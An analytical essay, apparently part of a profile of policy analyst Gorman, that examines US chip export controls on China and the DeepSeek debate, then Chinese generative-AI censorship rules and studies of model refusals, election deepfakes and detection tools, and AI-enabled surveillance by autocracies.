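Gorman accepted the argument that banning exports to China can hurt the United States more than China when companies elsewhere sell the same product. If American companies cannot sell China a machine that a Japanese company also makes, China buys the Japanese machine and loses perhaps a few months. The American company loses the sale and money for research, while its competitor grows. Business groups such as the Semiconductor Industry Association also make this argument, partly out of self-interest. Gorman added that the damage depends on how far American firms dominate the market, since rivals need time to replace a product that only Americans make.

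Gorman's model for getting allies to cooperate was investment screening, in which governments review foreign investment coming into a country (inbound) or going out of it (outbound) for security risks. A 2018 US law strengthened inbound screening and directed officials to share information with allies and help them build their own systems. It also allowed lighter review for investors from countries with strong screening. Gorman called the result "a resounding success" and noted that 21 EU states had screening systems by October 2023, up from 11 in 2017.

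The US help probably explains only part of that rise. The count starts a year before the American law, and European governments were already acting. Germany, France and Italy asked for EU action in February 2017, after a Chinese company bought the German robot maker Kuka, and the European Commission proposed common rules that September. The EU adopted them in 2019 and urged every member to set up a system. The American incentive had little visible effect in the EU, because only Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand qualified for lighter review when Gorman testified. American advice may still have improved the new systems or sped up some governments' work, but the count doesn't measure either effect.

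Export controls are also harder to coordinate than inbound investment screening, because a government that bans an export gives up its companies' sales for a benefit shared with other countries, while screening a takeover protects its own companies. Gorman's figures therefore provide little evidence of whether allies would follow Washington on chip controls.

Gorman wanted a new multilateral control regime for emerging technologies that would take human rights abuses into account. The main existing regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from the 1990s, works by consensus and includes Russia. She had already asked for a new regime in June 2023, in the testimony published as *The United States, Europe, and China* (Gorman, 2023). Its seven recommendations to Congress also included a joint US-EU centre to measure how much technology leaks to China, and coordinated screening of outbound investment.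 The United States acted first on outbound investment, with rules on chips, quantum technology and AI that took effect in January 2025.

In that testimony, Gorman also said she expected Chinese theft of intellectual property to increase as export controls tightened, since a company that can't buy a design has more reason to steal it.

### Does China lead in 37 of 44 technologies?

In her opening statement to the House, published by the German Marshall Fund, Gorman cited the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's claim that China led in 37 of 44 technology areas, and added that there was "no definitive accounting". The caveat matters because the institute's tracker measures research, counting each country's share of the most-cited tenth of scientific papers on each technology from the past five years. A country can lead on this measure without making the best products or using them widely.

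The 2023 tracker ranked the United States first in advanced chip design and manufacturing, although Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. The United States also led in high-performance computing and natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots. These were three of the seven areas where China did not lead, and they were among the most important to the AI competition Gorman was describing.

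The institute has since extended the tracker. China led in 57 of 64 technologies in the 2024 edition and 66 of 74 in the December 2025 edition, about 89 per cent each time. These results are good grounds for taking Chinese science seriously and for Gorman's case for research funding, but weaker grounds for export controls, which work only where China depends on foreign products.

### DeepSeek and the debate over chip controls

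In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American reasoning models at a much lower reported cost. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with the original export rules. Critics took R1 as proof that the controls had failed, but it shows that clever engineers can do a lot with slightly weakened chips, not what they could do without them.

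Gorman defended the controls that May in a debate at Johns Hopkins University, Open to Debate's *Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI Through Chip Controls?* She and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman and CIA officer, argued yes. Susan Thornton, a former senior US diplomat for East Asia, and Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, argued no.

Gorman's best evidence came from DeepSeek's chief executive. *US-China chip export debate highlights risks for AI leadership* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that she quoted him as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He has an interest in seeing the bans lifted, but he was also admitting a weakness. Gorman argued that the United States and its allies held a "strategic choke point" in computing power, and that well-run controls would have more effect as models needed more computing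 power.

Triolo replied that most experts put Chinese companies only three months behind. According to The Debrief's *Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI and Stop a Chip War*, he also complained that Washington had never clearly stated what the controls were for. Gorman said they were meant to slow China so that American and allied companies could take the lead. By that standard, a short gap doesn't show that the controls failed, because without them the gap might have been shorter, or China might have been ahead. The same reasoning makes her position hard to disprove, and her analysis centre would have been useful here.

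Thornton said the controls caused American companies to lose a third of the world technology market, strained relations with allies and raised the risk of conflict over Taiwan. On the commercial point, Gorman replied that the industry's problem was supply rather than demand. If Nvidia can sell all its chips outside China, losing Chinese customers costs it little. This argument holds only while chips are scarce, and it does not apply to companies that sell chipmaking tools. Gorman is not reported to have responded on Taiwan.

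Thornton and Triolo also argued that the controls had pushed Chinese companies to innovate and work together. Gorman had described much the same danger in the LiDAR exchange, and in 2025 she in effect assumed that advanced chips are much harder to leapfrog. China's push for self-sufficiency also predates the chip controls. Xi Jinping was already warning in 2020 about dependence on core technologies that others controlled. The controls probably changed demand, by giving Chinese AI companies that had preferred Nvidia a reason to buy from Huawei.

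### Chip sales to China and the position in 2026

In the week of the debate, the Trump administration withdrew a Biden rule, not yet in force, that would have limited AI chip exports to most of the world, and announced new measures to tighten controls on China. In December 2025, however, it said it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, as Chris McGuire explained at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing the next day. The H200 was far more capable than any chip Nvidia could legally sell there before.

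Many in Congress objected. Medill on the Hill reported that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the chips would affect "real wars". Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, compared the sales to giving China the propulsion systems of American nuclear submarines (Pottinger, 2026). His comparison leaves out the range of uses that Gorman considered distinctive about AI. The decision is difficult because an H200 can serve a hospital or an army, while a submarine's propulsion system has only one purpose.

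Helen Toner of Georgetown University, another supporter of controls, made a more measured case. In Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025), she called access to advanced chips the United States' "biggest advantage." She thought the controls had succeeded despite poor enforcement.

Production estimates support Toner. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, estimated that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the 6.9 million or so for the United States. If the controls are speeding up China's chip industry, the effect was still small four years after they began, though new factories take years to build, so a larger effect could come later.

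The gap in models is much narrower. In late 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese and some months behind. The leading American companies also had stronger unreleased models, so the public comparison probably understates their lead. China has stayed close with far fewer chips, which is evidence against the view that the controls would stop it from doing so. But it has not caught up, and its AI companies still name chips as a major constraint.

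Some of China's progress comes through the gaps Gorman listed in 2024, and some through a route that chip controls don't cover. At a House hearing in April 2026, committee chairman John Moolenaar said Chinese companies were using Western AI models to develop their own, buying what they legally could and stealing the rest. The Coalition for Prosperous America responded in *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models* that the witnesses had pointed to more obvious problems. The article also discussed the MATCH Act, a bill that would need support from the EU, Japan and South Korea, so Gorman's point about rival suppliers still applied.

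### One race or several

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks Washington pays too much attention to who invents a technology and too little to who uses it. He told the Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2023 that China lagged far behind the United States in adopting cloud computing and industrial software, which he considered similar to AI (Delaney, *China’s adoption of AI isn’t as great as Washington fears*). Gorman's comparison of AI to electricity and the steam engine supports Ding's argument, because those technologies made countries rich once factories had reorganised around them, which took decades. If AI follows the same pattern, a few months' lead in building the best model matters less than Gorman's talk of a "head start" implies.

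Ding's figures are three years old, and they concern older technologies rather than AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) argued that industry constraints and government policy had led Chinese developers to compete along other lines of progress. Jason Oxman, who heads an American technology trade association, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that China's technology was increasingly competitive, "especially in developing markets" (Oxman, 2026). That competitiveness should worry Gorman more than the gap between the top models, since these markets include some of the politically undecided countries that concerned her in 2019. Chip controls may slow China's best laboratories without making American technology cheaper for those countries.

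In 2023 Gorman told the House committee that AI weapons needed international ground rules, because a misunderstanding could quickly become a catastrophe. Carlos Gimenez, a Florida Republican, answered that China would break any agreement and that only permanent American dominance could deter it. Gorman agreed that staying ahead came first, but she was "skeptical" that the United States could keep a lead large enough to neutralise the threat. She wanted democracies to lead a coalition that would set the rules. Two years later Triolo complained that the chip controls had so far prevented any real cooperation with China on AI safety. Democracies could agree on rules without China, but Gimenez was worried about China's weapons.

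## Generative AI, Chinese censorship and election deepfakes

Gorman thinks generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and video, endangers political speech in two ways. A state can control what it produces, and anyone can use it to deceive voters. She raised the first danger with the U.S.-China commission in June 2023 and worked on the second through the 2024 elections.

### Three sets of rules

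In her testimony to the commission, Gorman compared how the EU, the United States and China were regulating AI. The EU's binding AI Act and the voluntary American guidance both sort systems by risk. Under the Act, high-risk systems, such as those in medical devices or law enforcement, need an assessment before they reach the market, and chatbots must meet transparency rules.

China's draft rules of April 2023 also required AI systems to "reflect socialist core values". Companies would be responsible for whatever their systems produced and would have to apply to the internet regulator for a security assessment. Gorman thought the Communist Party feared that citizens would use chatbots and image generators to spread liberal ideas or undermine its leaders.

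Gorman cited Midjourney, an American company whose software generates images from text, as an example of how such censorship could reach other countries. Midjourney blocked images of Xi Jinping while allowing satire of other leaders, although users could easily evade the block at first. Its chief executive, David Holz, had written that political satire in China was "pretty not-okay" and that letting people there use the technology mattered more than letting users make satire.

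Holz had a point, since a tool that China blocks is no use to people there. But his solution also stopped Americans from mocking Xi. Gorman worried that governments were too busy with deepfakes, biased algorithms and the risk of human extinction to notice this kind of censorship, and said such questions "should not receive a pass" in the TTC or the G7's talks on AI. She didn't say what governments should do. The First Amendment would probably protect Midjourney's choice in the United States, so talks couldn't easily achieve more than a rule that companies disclose such restrictions.

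### What China now requires

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023, about a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force. They were milder than the draft. The Decoder reported that the final version dropped a proposed fine of up to 100,000 yuan and required a security review only for services offered to the public.

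Companies must still uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. They also have to label AI-made images and video, and report illegal content to the authorities. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. By November 2025, 611 services had completed this registration, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia. Regulators must also act against foreign services that break the rules, which gives a company like Midjourney a reason to censor itself if it wants Chinese users.

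*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) is a national standard that has been in force since November 2025. It lists 31 risks, including discrimination and breaches of privacy as well as subversion, and at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled output must be free of all of them. The suggested tests use a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and at least 500 questions that the model should refuse.

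The model should *not* refuse another 500 questions, on subjects that include China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". To pass, a company therefore has to train its model to give acceptable answers about politics rather than refuse to discuss it.

### How Chinese models behave

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. According to CEIAS, the Chinese models refused to answer 30 to 60 per cent of the time and the Western ones at most 3 per cent. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, so differences in technology cannot fully explain it. Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the gap.

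In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse a lot are just cautious by giving them the same request and changing only the country it concerned. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional. They were also more sensitive to whether a request would help people organise than to whether it criticised the government, even for peaceful rallies supporting the government. Earlier research found the same pattern in Chinese social media censorship, which often leaves criticism up but tends to remove calls to gather.

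Overall refusal rates can hide this pattern. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that in tests on Wikipedia material from July to September 2025, DeepSeek's model refused 2.5 per cent of the time in English, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (1.2 per cent) and GPT-4.1 (3.9 per cent). DeepSeek's model stood out for the topics it refused, which included freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals.

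China's rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China, and developers can adjust their models for other markets. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese models aimed at the domestic market portrayed political figures differently from those aimed abroad. But anyone can download an open-weight model, and the copy keeps what it learned in training. According to the China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese media, versions of DeepSeek's R1 that outsiders had "uncensored" still repeated the party line that Taiwan has been part of China "since ancient times". ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reports that censorship has not put off foreign users. These findings are better evidence for Gorman's view that technology carries political values than the disputed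 votes on 5G standards are.

American models can be affected too. Osmonbekov (2026) described a study in Nature that found Chinese state media in AI training data and evidence that it can influence answers about China. Researchers also found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both now older models, gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. In Gorman's Midjourney example, an executive chose to censor, but training data can influence answers without anyone at an American company choosing that result, so a rule about disclosing blocks would not help.

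### Advice for election officials

In an August 2023 opinion article for The Hill, *We can't let AI take over the 2024 election*, Gorman warned that the presidential election would face a wave of AI-made audio and images. Her examples included fake pictures of ballot stuffing, imitations of trusted officials' voices, and scam calls that could discourage people from voting. She wanted Congress to require political advertisers to disclose AI-made content, and campaigns to make a voluntary pledge until such a law passed.

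*The ASD AI Election Security Handbook* (Gorman and Levine, 2024), published in February, advises the people who run elections. David Levine, Gorman's colleague at the Alliance for Securing Democracy, had been elections director of Ada County, Idaho. Gorman and Levine thought AI-assisted hacking was unlikely to prevent voting or corrupt the count where officials used paper ballots and audits. They were more worried about "perception hacking", in which an attacker only has to make people believe that someone has tampered with an election. They also warned of the "liar's dividend", meaning that once fakes are common, a liar can dismiss real evidence as fake.

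Several of the 11 recommendations are ordinary security measures that would be worth taking even if attackers never used AI. Gorman and Levine urged election offices to move to .gov web addresses, which only a quarter of election websites used, and to require a second proof of identity at login. They also advised offices to keep paper voter registration cards within reach in case ransomware locks the digital signatures used to check postal ballots, as reportedly happened in Hall County, Georgia, in 2020. Other recommendations dealt with AI more directly, such as rehearsing an AI-driven attack or publishing commonly requested records in advance so that large numbers of machine-written requests would not overwhelm officials.

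Some officials thought the warnings were a risk in their own right. The Brennan Center quoted David Triplett, the elections manager of Ramsey County, Minnesota, who wondered whether talk of AI's power was "fueling even more paranoia". Gorman and Levine shared the concern and told officials not to catastrophise. But their handbook described judges overturning a legitimate result because of fabricated evidence, which is hard to publicise without causing some of the alarm that concerned Triplett.

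### Counting election deepfakes

Gorman also led the German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images* project, an online map of election deepfakes that was public by October 2024. Four colleagues collected the data. The map covers deepfakes from 1 September 2023, shortly before Slovakia's election. Days before that vote, fake audio circulated in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging the election and raising the price of beer.

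The German Marshall Fund team looked for cases through news alerts, public databases and tips. A case had to have received international coverage or a fact-check. If only a local outlet had reported it, the team looked for a second source. Several fakes that told the same story at about the same time counted as one case. The team left out AI-written text.

The German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* lists 133 deepfakes in 30 countries. It reports a significant deepfake campaign in 39 per cent of elections since autumn 2023. AI-generated audio featured in 69 per cent of cases, video in 55 per cent and still images in 20 per cent. The team linked 36 cases to the 2024 American elections and four to the British election.

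These figures include only cases that journalists noticed. The map relies mainly on English-language media, and a long American campaign draws far more coverage than a short British one. Many of the fakes began in WhatsApp groups, where reporters could easily have missed others. The team noted that many cases, especially images, were not believable, that some were closer to campaign art than deception, and that their effect was uncertain.

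### Spotting fakes and proving what is real

On CBS News in July 2023, Gorman suggested that viewers check suspicious images for mouths that don't match the sound, an unnatural sheen, blurred faces or extra limbs. One fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest showed him with three legs. She also played a real clip of President Biden, which the presenter, Margaret Brennan, judged fake because he never blinked. Gorman concluded that context and source can matter more than appearance, and admitted that nobody can check every picture they see.

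Brennan's mistake supports Aspen Digital's *Deepfaked Public Figures* (2024), which advised against "spot-the-deepfake" messages that depend on individual skill. The visual clues have also become less reliable, while Gorman's advice to check the source has held up better. A writer for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, said that counting fingers had almost stopped working, and described inventing a political scandal, with news anchors and protest footage, in 28 minutes for eight dollars.

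Software can look for traces that people miss, but SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, says existing detectors often work on only certain types of deepfake. Gorman sat on the jury of its contest to develop better detectors. According to SPRIND's *Deepfake Detection and Prevention*, up to 12 teams worked for 13 months with as much as €725,000 each. In November 2025 the jury chose a team led by the director Christoph Behl, which had the best results both at detecting wholly AI-made images and at recognising genuine ones. The second result matters because a detector that labels real evidence as fake increases the liar's dividend.

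In her testimony and the handbook, Gorman also supported another approach, which is to mark content when it is created. A camera or program can attach a provenance record to a file, with information about how, when and sometimes by whom the file was made. Each later edit adds an entry, so a viewer can follow the file's history. C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies, publishes an open standard for these records. A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. Google's SynthID watermark is invisible to people, but software can detect it.

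Provenance records and watermarks both have gaps. A screenshot doesn't keep the original image's provenance record, and most genuine photographs never had one, so a missing record proves little. A complete record shows how someone made a file, but not whether they staged the scene. Watermarks usually survive copying better, but heavy editing can damage them, and a forger can choose a generator that doesn't add one. Google told Full Fact that its watermark can't show whether AI created a whole image or only altered one.

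These tools therefore do more to help honest people prove that something is real than to expose forgers. Gorman and Levine proposed, for example, that election offices attach provenance records to videos of their voting machines being tested. The same tools can also help censors. China already requires labels on AI-made images, and a record that names a picture's creator could endanger a dissident.

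### What deepfakes did in elections

Gorman was right that there would be many more deepfakes. In 2023 she cited an estimate that people would share 500,000 video and voice deepfakes that year. The News Media Coalition's *Deepfakes at industrial scale* gives an estimate of 8 million for 2025, though this includes still images, scams and sexual material as well as politics.

The effect of deepfakes on the 2024 elections is much less clear. Merica and Swenson (2024), in *Many political AI deepfakes are totally cartoonish*, reported that many fakes in the American campaign were too absurd to fool anyone, though they thought the technology was still shaping the election. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) analysed a database of political deepfakes and found that deceptive ones were only a fraction of the total, even at election time. Older editing methods also remained useful. Full Fact (2024)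 found that someone had slowed down a clip of Kamala Harris to make her sound drunk.

Even if only a small share of fakes are deceptive, one could do damage if it appeared at the right moment. Slovakia is the usual example, because the audio spread just before a close election and Šimečka's party lost. But that doesn't show that the recording caused the loss. Harris conceded the 2024 presidential race, so it didn't really test the handbook's warning that a losing candidate might use AI-made evidence to reject the result.

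Warnings have since shifted from persuasion to doubt. Before the 2026 American midterms, Biometric Update argued that AI fakes need only create enough fear or uncertainty to change how people behave. This is close to what Gorman and Levine had called perception hacking, and it is harder to measure than a false belief. Fakes have also become common outside elections. PBS NewsHour's *Tripped up by misinformation?* (2026) described an unprecedented number of AI-made images about the war in Iran. The evidence so far suggests that Gorman overestimated what deepfakes would do in 2024, but it is less relevant to the better and cheaper fakes that came later.

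### Does AI strengthen autocracies?

Gorman suggested in 2019 that AI might favour states that control information. Weber (2025) argues this more fully in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*. Secret police once had to listen to recordings themselves, but software can now combine camera footage, purchases and travel records for a whole population. Weber thinks this may let the authorities prevent protests.

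Protest has kept rising in China, which should be the best example of digital control suppressing dissent. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites the China Dissent Monitor, which has recorded more incidents even as that control has tightened. People still protest over unpaid wages, seized land and pollution, because censoring a complaint online doesn't remove its cause. In 2022, protests against Covid lockdowns spread despite heavy censorship and ended in open criticism of the country's leaders.

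A rising number of protests doesn't mean that surveillance has failed, because there might have been far more without it, as Carrozza and colleagues acknowledge. A dispute over wages also threatens the party less than an organised opposition would. Carrozza and colleagues accept, too, that digital monitoring has enabled repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang on an unprecedented scale. The evidence counts against the claim that AI gives an established autocracy complete control, but not against the weaker claim that it makes repression easier.

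The risk may be greater in countries that are only partly democratic. Sceptics doubt that buyers of Chinese cameras can copy China's system, which it built over decades on top of a large network of police, officials and neighbourhood committees. Weber replies that Chinese companies often train the buyers too. In Zambia, Huawei engineers helped officials get into opposition politicians' phones after the officials had failed to do so themselves. Carrozza and colleagues also consider partly democratic countries the most exposed, because they can now buy surveillance they could never have built. Once a government has connected its cameras to a national identity database, even a more democratic successor may struggle to remove them.
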